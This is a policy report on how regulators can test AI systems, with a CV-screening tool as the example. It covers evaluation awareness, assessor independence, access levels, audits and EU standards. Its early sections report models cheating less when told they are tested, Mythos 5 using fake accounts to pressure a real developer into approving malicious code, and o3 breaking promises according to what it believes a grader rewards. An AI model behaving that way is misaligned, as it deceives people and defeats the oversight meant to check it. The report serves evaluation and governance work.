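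*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In the experiment, peralice added one line to a task designed to tempt the model into cheating. The line stated that the task was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. This result may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's, despite seeming to contradict it, because the added line hinted at the objective as well as announcing a test. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also exploited an accidental flaw in an ordinary programming benchmark. If the pattern holds, a low cheating rate on obvious traps is weak evidence of how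 a model behaves in the rest of its work.

A provider may argue that a failure doesn't count because the model thought the situation was artificial. AISI had to consider this argument after a cybersecurity evaluation it ran in July 2026, in which Anthropic's earlier model Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer outside the test into approving malicious code. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A regulator should adopt the same rule, because otherwise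 providers could explain away almost any failure.

Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

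### Siding with the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, observers cannot tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows what it believes its grader rewards or what it believes its developer wants. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one training run. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the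 grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

An early version broke its promise 40% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time after reading that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a task where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

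The researchers used documents because a capable model might treat a statement in its instructions as a test. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party each time on short programming tasks. The versions of o3 had received no safety training, and the results don't show how often a released product breaks promises. But they show that a model's honesty in a test can depend on what it has learned about graders. A model could score highly on a test of honesty because it is honest or because it has learned that graders like honesty, and in the second case it might behave differently where it expects no grader.

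### What a regulator can require

*Unpublished test items*, like those Gray Swan uses, become less effective each time the regulator reuses them, because test CVs pass through the provider's servers and the provider can keep copies. A regulator therefore needs new items for each round, or a binding rule requiring the provider to delete its copies. Keeping the items secret also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in them, and does not prevent a model from recognising the general style of a test.

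*Tests built from real usage* make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. Invented CVs often have fictional employers, tidy career histories and similar phrasing. A regulator could require testers to start from applications that employers have already received, remove the personal details and make the matched pairs from those. Removing the details protects applicants but can make the files look artificial. Past applications also contain few examples of rare attacks, so red-teamers would still have to invent those.

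The closest equivalent of an on-road emissions test is *a comparison of test and deployment records*. OpenAI has begun to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured. For the CV tool, a regulator could open an ordinary customer account without identifying itself and upload the 2,000 matched pairs to an invented, unadvertised vacancy, so that no real applicant would lose a place. The provider would run the same pairs in its laboratory. If results varied as much as in the earlier hypothetical test, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the gap between men and women differed by more than about two percentage points between the two runs. This method works only once the tool is on sale, and a new account with a single vacancy may look suspicious. Records of real applications avoid the need for such an account, but they contain no matched pairs, so a difference from the laboratory results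 may only mean that the applicants were different. Monitoring after release can collect such records for longer.

*Disclosure of training on similar tests* would help the regulator choose tests that the model has not been trained on. If the provider used name-swapped CVs in training, for example, the testers could vary clubs, schools and career breaks instead. The regulator should not penalise the provider for the disclosure alone, because training on such CVs is also a sensible way to reduce discrimination. The main difficulty is that the tool company rents its model and may not know what the model maker trained it on. The rule would also have to define "similar", or each company would choose its own definition.

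*Reporting how often the model mentioned a test* is easy when the system produces written reasoning. But a low count is weak evidence that the model didn't suspect a test, because a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. A pass mark for mentions would be worse than none, because a provider could meet it by training the model not to mention tests.

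A regulator learns more if the provider must also run the test with its objective stated. The CV tool's testers could add a line to its instructions saying that the exercise checks for equal treatment of men and women, and repeat the 2,000 pairs. If the gap shrinks, the tool's behaviour depends on how the model interprets the task, and the regulator should give more weight to results from the ordinary customer account. If nothing changes, being tested may not affect the model's behaviour, or the model may already have detected the test in the first run.

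## Choosing assessors and giving them access

A provider can't run all of these checks on itself. If its staff write the test CVs, they will know what is in them, and if it opens a customer account as a test, it will know who is behind the account. A regulator therefore has to decide which tests need an outside assessor, who qualifies as one, and what the provider must let that assessor see.

### Five kinds of tester

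| Tester | Knowledge | Independence | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Knows the product best, but may share its designers' blind spots | None | Lowest | Can start at once |
| A paid outside firm | Varies; sees what the contract allows | Weak if the provider chooses and pays the firm | High | Weeks, plus time to agree a contract |
| An accredited body | An accreditation body has checked it, for one kind of assessment | Formal rules on conflicts of interest, though the provider usually pays | High | Slower if few bodies are accredited |
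| A government institute | Can be excellent, especially on security | No commercial ties, but open to political pressure | Taxpayers pay | Depends on its other work |
| Independent researchers | Varied; often see only what customers see | Strong, unless they need the provider's goodwill | Low for the provider | Often only after release |

At a Princeton CITP workshop on independent evaluation, Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence criticised the standard practice in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". The provider's own tests are still worth requiring, because only the provider has the resources to test every small change. An outsider can then repeat a sample of those tests and do the work that depends on secrecy or a willingness to find faults.

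Governments would struggle to do all the outside testing themselves because they find it hard to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors do most of the work while public authorities set the rules, supervise the auditors and punish negligence. It argues that this division also keeps power over AI from concentrating in one institution. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a similar concern about an American executive order on the cyber abilities of new models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Federation proposes adding federally funded research centres as assessors, since they take no money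 from developers.

The supply of assessors limits all these plans. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most capable models. Testing a CV-screening tool requires more common skills, so a regulator of hiring software should have more firms to choose from.

### What independence has to exclude

An assessor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still be lenient if the provider decides whether to hire it again next year. Brundage and colleagues report that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. If the regulator picks the firm from a list, an assessor no longer gains business by being lenient.

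Auditing rules elsewhere often treat a firm's independence as doubtful when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) have so few developers that specialist firms may be unable to stay below those limits. Hiring software has many more providers, so a 15% limit is realistic there.

An insurer, a fund run by the regulator, or an industry-wide levy could also pay for the assessment instead of the provider. Brundage and colleagues find insurers and regulators promising but recommend no model yet, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate risk assessments, but they care about harms that lead to claims, and an applicant who never learns why the CV tool ranked her low will not make a claim. A fund run by the regulator therefore seems the better choice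 for assessing discrimination.

The provider also needs a chance to correct factual errors in a draft report, but not the power to soften or block its conclusions. If the regulator receives the draft on the same day as the provider, it can see any later changes. Providers can ask to remove genuine secrets from the published version if somebody independent has read the full one. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has read the full version of a developer's safety document in this way, and could then say publicly whether the cuts were reasonable.

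Other ties can be harder to see. A firm that sells the provider advice may end up assessing its own work, and an assessor may own the provider's shares or hope for a job there. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, require other team members to disclose theirs, and impose a waiting period on people who move between the auditor and the company in either direction. A comparison of developers' practices by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists Microsoft's red team among the outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI at the time, so a regulator shouldn't count its testers as independent, even if their work was excellent.

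Even unpaid researchers have a reason to soften their criticism of a model if they need the developer's permission to test the next one. A legal right of access for qualified assessors would remove that pressure.

### How accreditation tests competence

ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 for bodies that certify AI management systems. These systems consist of the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets the requirements for them. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers of management systems. It covers conflicts of interest, technical competence, the use of outside experts, the length of audits, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates.

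According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the standard specifies how much expertise each audit role needs, and certifiers must now comply with it to work under accreditation. An accreditation body can compare those criteria with the records of the people in each role. It is harder to judge how long an audit should be. In ISO's final draft, the calculation starts with the number of people involved in the AI life cycle and is then adjusted. Eight people could run a CV tool that ranks a million applications, so the audit would be too short without a large adjustment.

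This accreditation covers audits of management systems, so it doesn't show that an assessor can attack the CV tool. A regulator should ask for separate evidence of that skill, such as past findings or success against the copy with a filter secretly removed.

The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, with exceptions, but the Code only briefly describes what "qualified" means. In June 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asked for experts to help it draw up independence and qualification requirements. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) sought people with experience of high-quality evaluations or a strong record in AI governance for an online workshop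 planned for 15 July. A similar emphasis on past work would suit the requirements, since many good red-teamers have no relevant degree.

### Levels of access

With black-box access, an assessor sends inputs to a model and reads the outputs. The developer can still give the assessor more than customers get, such as the model's written reasoning, a way to switch off the filters, or a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse harmful requests. If the ordinary model refuses to plan a cyberattack, the assessor can use the helpful-only version to find out whether the model lacks the ability or was only trained to refuse.

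Grey-box access adds some internal signals, of which the most useful are often log-probabilities. These show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Suppose a model picks a certain CV over a rival's 52% of the time when it carries a man's name and 48% when it carries a woman's. An assessor who sees only the answers would need about 1,200 runs of each version before the gap exceeded the usual margin of error. Log-probabilities can give both percentages from one run each, provided the model answers without reasoning first. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the assessor's own examples to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

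White-box access lets an assessor examine and alter everything inside the model, which may reveal signs of a hidden ability. Brundage and colleagues use "outside-the-box" for material outside the model, including training data, source code, logs and internal documents. They also want auditors to interview staff, who can say whether the company follows its written procedures.

The EU Code provides for evaluators to have "appropriate" access. It gives examples, such as internal signals and model versions with the fewest safeguards, but doesn't specify when an evaluator needs each one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to fill this gap and matches them to the Code's three standards for what is appropriate: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods.

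| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What an assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, best practice | Queries, written reasoning, helpful-only version, filters on or off | System instructions, topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | The tests found no obvious dangerous ability or weakness |
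| AL2, state of the art | Also log-probabilities, fine-tuning and the filters' responses | Also tool settings and detailed internal test methods | At least 20 business days | A more reliable estimate of what the model can do and how well its safeguards resist attack |
| AL3, more innovative | Also all internal signals and direct access to the filters | Also the make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate, with a check on the company's own results and a search for hidden abilities |

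Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result. They think developers could offer AL2 already. They also argue that one kind of access cannot replace another. A complete description of the training data won't reveal a backdoor that shows up only in the model's internal signals, and a tester with three days can't use a thousand pages of documents.

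The proposal is a good basis for a rule, but it is imprecise about time. Charnock and colleagues say AL1 assessors have too little time to design their own tests or repeat failed ones, yet the proposal gives these assessors at least 20 business days, which the paper elsewhere treats as enough for both. They also acknowledge that the Code is open to other interpretations. A regulator should write the list of items and the number of days into the duty, because "best practice" can get worse if every company offers less.

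### What outside testers have received

The Future of Life Institute's comparison covers eight developers' models in late 2025, all of which now have successors. It relies partly on the companies' own answers to a survey. Five of the eight reported some outside testing:

| Model | Outside testers | Longest access before release | Deepest access reported | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | About a week | A pre-release version | By the testers, after company review |
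| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Two to three weeks | Helpful-only version | Pre-release work needs company approval |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Three to five weeks | Queries with filters off | Google DeepMind wrote the reports |
| xAI's Grok 4 | Unnamed | More than five weeks | Helpful-only version | By the testers, after company review |
| Z.ai's GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government-linked academy | Not stated | Helpful-only version | By the testers, without approval, after release |

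The time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from Charnock and colleagues. The Institute found no mention of outside testing for the models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Two of the best-known developers therefore gave outsiders less than the 20 business days that the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. xAI reported giving more, but Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have exceeded 20 days, and xAI named no tester who could confirm its answer. Requiring providers to name their assessors would make such statements easy to check.

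METR published its full report on GPT-5, but OpenAI has the final say over what its system cards include about outside tests. OpenAI's outside tests also finished after the model was in wide use inside the company, which is too late if the danger is that employees misuse the model or that it causes damage internally.

Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes update a model in the middle of a test, or switch to a weaker version without notice when their servers are busy. They also report that low query limits can make a large test impossible, and that companies often won't promise not to train on the test questions. An access duty should therefore require the provider to keep the same model version throughout the test, allow enough queries to complete it, and get the assessor's consent before keeping the test material or training on it.

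### How much an audit can assure

A deep look at one model may reveal little about its developer. The company might run another version internally without safeguards, or give a large customer one with different filters. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover whole companies, and they grade them by how much confidence the conclusion deserves:

| Assurance level | Typical length | Rough cost | What the audit could still miss |
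|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training of other models |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade detection |

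At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff and check that the model they examined is the one on sale. Levels 3 and 4 are meant to detect deliberate deception, and would require technology and organisation that did not exist in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They call their cost estimates highly uncertain.

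A level 1 audit could satisfy a law that required only an "independent audit", though the public might assume that the auditor had ruled out fraud. The regulator should name the level, or at least require the report to list what the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues also want conclusions to expire when the conditions behind them change. Both ideas would suit a small product such as the CV tool, whose audit could specify the model version and filters it covers and expire when the provider replaces either.

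### Providers' objections

Microsoft objected to compulsory outside assessment while the EU was drafting its Code. Its *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* points out that the AI Act lets developers choose internal or external testing, and adds that there are few expert assessors and no established way to judge the quality of their work. An earlier paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objects to "non-restrictive" access for evaluators and prefers outside research and bug bounties. The Bundestag lobby register's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) records that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent both papers to the German government in early 2025. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, likewise describes outside assessment as a supplement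 to internal work "where appropriate".

Microsoft wanted the Code to encourage outside assessment only if a model posed new risks and the developer lacked expertise but could find a qualified assessor. The final Code requires outside assessment but exempts models that are similarly safe to existing ones, and developers that cannot find an assessor after reasonable efforts. It was right to drop the condition about expertise, because an expert developer still has a commercial interest in the result. The exemption for a shortage of assessors is reasonable for now, but a developer could make the shortage worse by offering terms that no good assessor would accept. Publishing the terms would show whether a developer had done this.

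Trade secrets are a concern because an assessor may work for several competitors. Log-probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's design. Charnock and colleagues recommend confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, records of every file opened and, for the most sensitive documents, a reading room on the company's premises. Companies negotiating mergers already use small "clean teams", who see the other company's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

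*Theft of model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) would be more serious, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. But assessors can examine internal signals through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Anthropic and AISI have also tried protected hardware that keeps each side's material hidden from the other, though only with small models that were not in commercial use. A Google-supported report by RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, matches types of access with their security risks. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft EU rules would give the Commission access to weights, so developers may have to solve this problem anyway.

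*Delay* is the hardest objection to answer fully. Four weeks is a long time in this industry, and the model may change before release. A standard contract and a single contact person at the company save time at the start, and access to log-probabilities reduces the number of test runs needed. Testers can begin with an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one. Regulators should accept the remaining delay for a first release or a major change, but not for every small update.

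### Researchers nobody invited

An invited assessor with a special account can't see how a product works for ordinary users. A researcher may have to open several accounts and break the terms of use to find out whether a provider notices somebody practising attacks. The provider could then close the accounts or sue.

A safe harbour is a legal rule or a company's promise that protects good-faith research under set conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for such research and for audits, provided the researchers follow established practice, but warn against leaving no one liable for harm. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, has asked for strong protection for evaluators in future versions of the EU Code.

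For the CV tool, the protection could cover researchers who use invented applicants and vacancies, avoid real people's data, stop if they disrupt the service, and give the tool's provider 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. It should prevent account closures as well as lawsuits, because losing access would end most projects. It also has to bind the model maker, whose terms may forbid attacks on the model even if the tool's provider welcomes them.

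### The tester for the CV tool

The provider can run the routine tests after small changes. For the first release and major changes, a regulator could fill in the field like this:

The regulator selects an outside firm from a public list. The provider pays a fixed fee into a fund run by the regulator, which pays the firm whatever the result. The firm must not own shares in the provider, have sold it other services in the past two years, or earn more than 15% of its income from testing it. The team includes people who have found flaws in language-model systems, a recruiter and someone trained in statistics. For at least 20 business days, the provider gives the team access to a fixed copy of the tool, its instructions, scoring scheme, extraction program, filters and past test results, and lets them interview its engineers. The firm writes the test CVs, and the provider may not keep them or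 train on them. The firm sends its draft report to the provider and the regulator on the same day. The provider has 10 business days to correct factual errors, and its comments appear in an appendix.

The expert attacks in the effort table take 200 hours. At an illustrative €150 an hour, that comes to €30,000, before the automated tests, the report and the retest. A large provider could easily afford this, but the cost might keep a start-up out of the market. Because the money passes through a fund, the regulator can charge small companies less without giving them a weaker test.

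The tool company cannot provide the internal signals of a model it rents. It can pass on whatever its supplier offers, which may include log-probabilities, and ask the supplier for any outside assessment report on the model. If the supplier refuses both, the firm should record that it treated the model as a black box and limit its conclusions to the behaviour it observed in the tool.

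## What the standards define and what they leave to the provider

An outside firm with 20 days, a fixed copy of the CV tool and an independent fee still needs criteria to assess the tool against. The EU relies on harmonised standards to provide them. So far, these standards specify how a provider should organise its work in far more detail than what its product has to achieve.

### Four kinds of standard

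The European standard for bicycle helmets, EN 1078, contains a test method and a performance requirement. In the test method, a laboratory fits the helmet to a metal head, drops it onto a flat steel anvil at about 5.4 metres per second and measures the shock. The performance requirement limits that shock to 250 times the acceleration of gravity. A process standard would instead set out the steps of a task, such as finding the ways a helmet can fail. A management standard would cover how the manufacturer assigns responsibility, trains staff, keeps records and corrects mistakes.

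AI has standards of all four kinds ("prEN" marks a draft European standard):

| Kind | Examples for AI | What it could settle for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Management | ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 | Who approves a test for unequal treatment, and where the results go |
| Process | prEN 18228 on risk, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 on testing | That the company looks for risks and plans tests for them |
| Test method | ISO/IEC 23282 on evaluating language systems | How to count a correct result |
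| Performance | China's GB/T 45654-2025, with its 90% mark | The largest gap between men and women that the tool may show |

Only a performance requirement sets a pass mark, and none of the European drafts discussed below includes a minimum result in its published scope.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines how an organisation manages its AI, so the certificate does not show that any product passed a test.

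Suppose the CV company's policy requires a test for unequal treatment before every release, and a manager's approval of the result. The auditor finds the test report and the manager's signature. The report shows that men's names reach the top twenty more often than women's, by eight percentage points. The manager approved the release because the company's own limit is ten points. The company followed its system, so the auditor may have no grounds for refusing the certificate. An employer who sees the certificate on the company's website may then assume that somebody checked the tool for discrimination and found none.

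The certificate still has some value for a regulator, because a company that keeps such records will find it hard to deny later what it knew.

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose but found it unsuitable, because the standard and the Act define risk differently and their management systems have different aims. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. If the CV tool marks down older applicants and nobody notices, the risk to the company may be small even though the harm to the applicants is large.

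### EN 18286, the first standard cited for the Act

CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 specifically for Article 17. Their working group agreed unanimously on a draft on 14 October 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce. Digital Policy Alert reports that the two bodies adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and published it that month. The Official Journal cited it on 14 October 2026, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. No other standard for the AI Act had been cited there by then.

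The draft that DIN and the other national standards bodies received for comment treats quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, whereas ordinary quality management treats it as meeting the requirements of customers and other interested parties. The CV tool's customer is the employer, who might be satisfied with a ranking that discriminates.

Some of the draft's clauses concern the organisation. The provider identifies the applicable legal requirements, decides which AI systems the quality system covers, writes a compliance strategy, assigns responsibilities, and makes sure it has the resources and competent staff it needs. Other clauses apply to each AI system from conception onwards and cover design, verification and validation (checks that the system meets its specification and suits its purpose), data, product documentation, suppliers, changes, monitoring after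 release, serious incidents and the correction of failures. An annex gives guidance on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights.

Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) compared the standard with ISO/IEC 42001 in a webinar, *EN 18286*, for the standards body and certifier BSI. They found that a company with a mature ISO/IEC 42001 system already meets most of the organisational requirements. Its gaps are most likely to be in the requirements about individual systems and regulators, such as verification for each system, incident reporting and communication with authorities. BSI sells certification and training, so it benefits if companies buy both standards, but the comparison is consistent with the Commission's decision.

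For the CV tool, EN 18286 helps with four of the eight fields. The clauses on suppliers and changes relate to the trigger, because the company needs a procedure for when its model maker releases a new version. The clauses on competence, documentation and failures relate to the tester, the record and the consequence, respectively. But Article 17 only requires the provider to write down its test procedures and how often it will carry them out. The provider chooses both, so a company could run a poor test on schedule, with trained staff and complete records.

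The legal benefit of following EN 18286 is limited too. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard to Article 17, which imposes a duty on the provider. The requirements for the high-risk system are in Articles 9 to 15, and the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes* describes the presumption of conformity as covering those articles. This wording leaves some doubt about whether the presumption extends to Article 17. Even if it does, an authority can accept that the tool company has a sound quality system and still demand evidence about the tool.

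### The risk standard and the missing level

Article 9 requires a risk management system, and prEN 18228 is the draft standard for it. Under CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the provider first adopts a policy and criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable. It identifies hazards from the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and evaluates each risk. It then applies controls according to a set hierarchy and verifies them.

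Residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls are applied. The draft has separate clauses on evaluating each residual risk and the system's overall residual risk. The overall evaluation matters for the CV tool because a two-point gap by sex and a two-point gap by age might each seem tolerable, but an older woman could face both.

The draft defines a test plan as a detailed description of the objectives and the means and schedule for achieving them. The plan is written down in the risk management file, so an assessor can compare it with what the testers did. The final test report has a weaker definition, as a summary of the testing that, according to a note, "may contain statistical analysis". Unless the clause on reporting is stricter than this definition, a provider could write "no failures in 20 attempts" without adding that the true failure rate might be as high as 14%.

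Applicants may hide instructions in their CVs, and it may also be unclear which standard covers this risk, one of the main ones for the CV tool. The draft's notes on foreseeable misuse refer to the behaviour of users, and an applicant is arguably not a user of the tool, so the risk may belong under the cybersecurity standard instead. An assessor should check that the provider has addressed it under at least one of the two standards.

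The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". This wording comes almost unchanged from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Leaving the levels out is reasonable because the same text has to cover a CV tool, exam-marking software and a system that controls a water supply, and no single level would suit them all. But for medical devices, other standards often set limits for specific kinds of product, such as how much electric current may leak into a patient. The main European AI drafts include no equivalent limits for hiring software.

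An assessor can still check a good deal:

- whether the provider set the criteria before it saw the results;
- whether two people applying them to the same data would reach the same verdict;
- whether they cover every serious risk and affected group, or only an average;
- whether the provider has evidence for the levels it chose;
- whether the tests were large enough to show that the system met them.

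A criterion can be objective and still too lax. "In 2,000 matched pairs, the gap between men and women does not exceed ten percentage points" is easy to test, but it would allow a tool that puts many women at a disadvantage.

An assessor who thinks ten points is far too many can also appeal to the state of the art, which providers must take into account. The draft defines this as what people in the field currently and generally accept as good practice. If most competing tools stay within three points, ten is hard to defend. If the whole industry is at ten, the argument fails, and only a level set by someone outside the industry would help. The draft allows for this by noting that other standards or regulations can require specific methods for particular systems.

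The Commission could object to the draft as well. Its checklist for reviewing standards includes whether the text is clear enough to rule out arbitrary choices and whether the tests are reproducible. A standard that lets every provider choose its own acceptable level seems hard to reconcile with those criteria.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

The draft on bias, prEN 18283, takes a similar approach. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, explains that providers must identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, they choose and justify a measure of bias and set their error tolerances before testing. They record these decisions in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation.

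The choice of fairness measure can decide the result. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. A tool that recommends 40 qualified men and 16 qualified women, and nobody else, has found 80% of the qualified people in each group, so it satisfies a measure called equal opportunity. But it has recommended 40% of the men and 16% of the women, so it fails demographic parity, which requires it to recommend the same share of each group. A tool that recommended 30 of each would satisfy demographic parity, but it would have to include at least ten unqualified women and leave out at least 20 qualified men. The draft acknowledges that when the qualified share differs between groups, no realistic tool can satisfy every measure of fairness at once.

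The matched-pair gap is yet another measure, so a provider whose tool fails one measure may be able to justify using another that it passes, unless the regulator specifies which measures to use.

The draft is stricter in another respect. According to Napolitano, a system passes its tests only if there is evidence that the system is acceptable. A small, inconclusive test should therefore count against the provider. However, the draft requires testing only of the data and the system's output, and recommends it for real-world outcomes. The company would have to test the tool's ranking, but it would not have to find out whom employers then invited to interview.

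### Where the other standards stand

Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July list from Luxembourg's standards authority, includes most of the drafts in the table below. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives the date on which the logging draft reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote on a draft. DIN's *AI Conformity assessment framework* describes the scope of prEN 18285. The table also includes a standard from ETSI, one of the three European standards organisations.

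| Standard | Scope | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, the automatic recording of events while a system runs | At enquiry since 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems | With the Commission for preview in November 2025; in development, July 2026 |
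| prEN 18283 | Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias | Open for public comment from October 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Procedures for conformity assessment under the AI Act, with or without a notified body | In development, July 2026 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems | Published in January 2026 |
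| ISO/IEC 42007 | Guidance for designing conformity assessment schemes for AI | In development, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Assessing the quality and safety of text-generating systems | Early stage; a working group has prepared a draft |

ETSI's EN 304 223 is a finished European standard, but the Commission addressed its AI Act request to CEN and CENELEC. Following the standard may improve the CV tool's security without giving the company a presumption of conformity.

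Accuracy and robustness are missing from the Luxembourg list. In November 2025, prEN 18229-2 covered them, and BSI's slides from July 2026 still showed this, but the Luxembourg list uses that number for transparency. The list covers only major standards, so the work may continue elsewhere. Testing duties depend heavily on both properties, so a regulator should find out which document now covers them before relying on the series.

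### Late standards and the Commission's fallback

The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, a year before the Act became law, and replaced the request in 2025. The committee therefore began work while the law was still changing. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 would have saved time, but the Commission had ruled that out.

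According to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, prEN 18228 was due to go to enquiry in February 2025 but did not do so until 7 May 2026.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures that the two organisations' technical boards took in October 2025 to speed up the work. The boards asked the AI committee to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups would then receive these drafts for information and final comments. The boards also decided that a standard could skip its final vote if the enquiry went well, in which case comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version. ETUC reported that some experts had concerns about these decisions, and that the committee's chair wrote an implementation plan to take account of those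 concerns.

The measures have not fully worked. The boards wanted the standards available by the end of 2026, but iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18228. The Official Journal cited EN 18286 three months after its adoption. At the same pace, it would cite prEN 18228 around the end of June 2027, about five months before the duties for hiring tools start on 2 December. That would leave providers very little time to rebuild a risk management process and repeat the tests.

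Article 41 of the 2024 Act allows the Commission to write *common specifications* itself when, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline or a standard does too little to protect fundamental rights. Following common specifications gives the same presumption of conformity as following a standard. Unlike with a standard, a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

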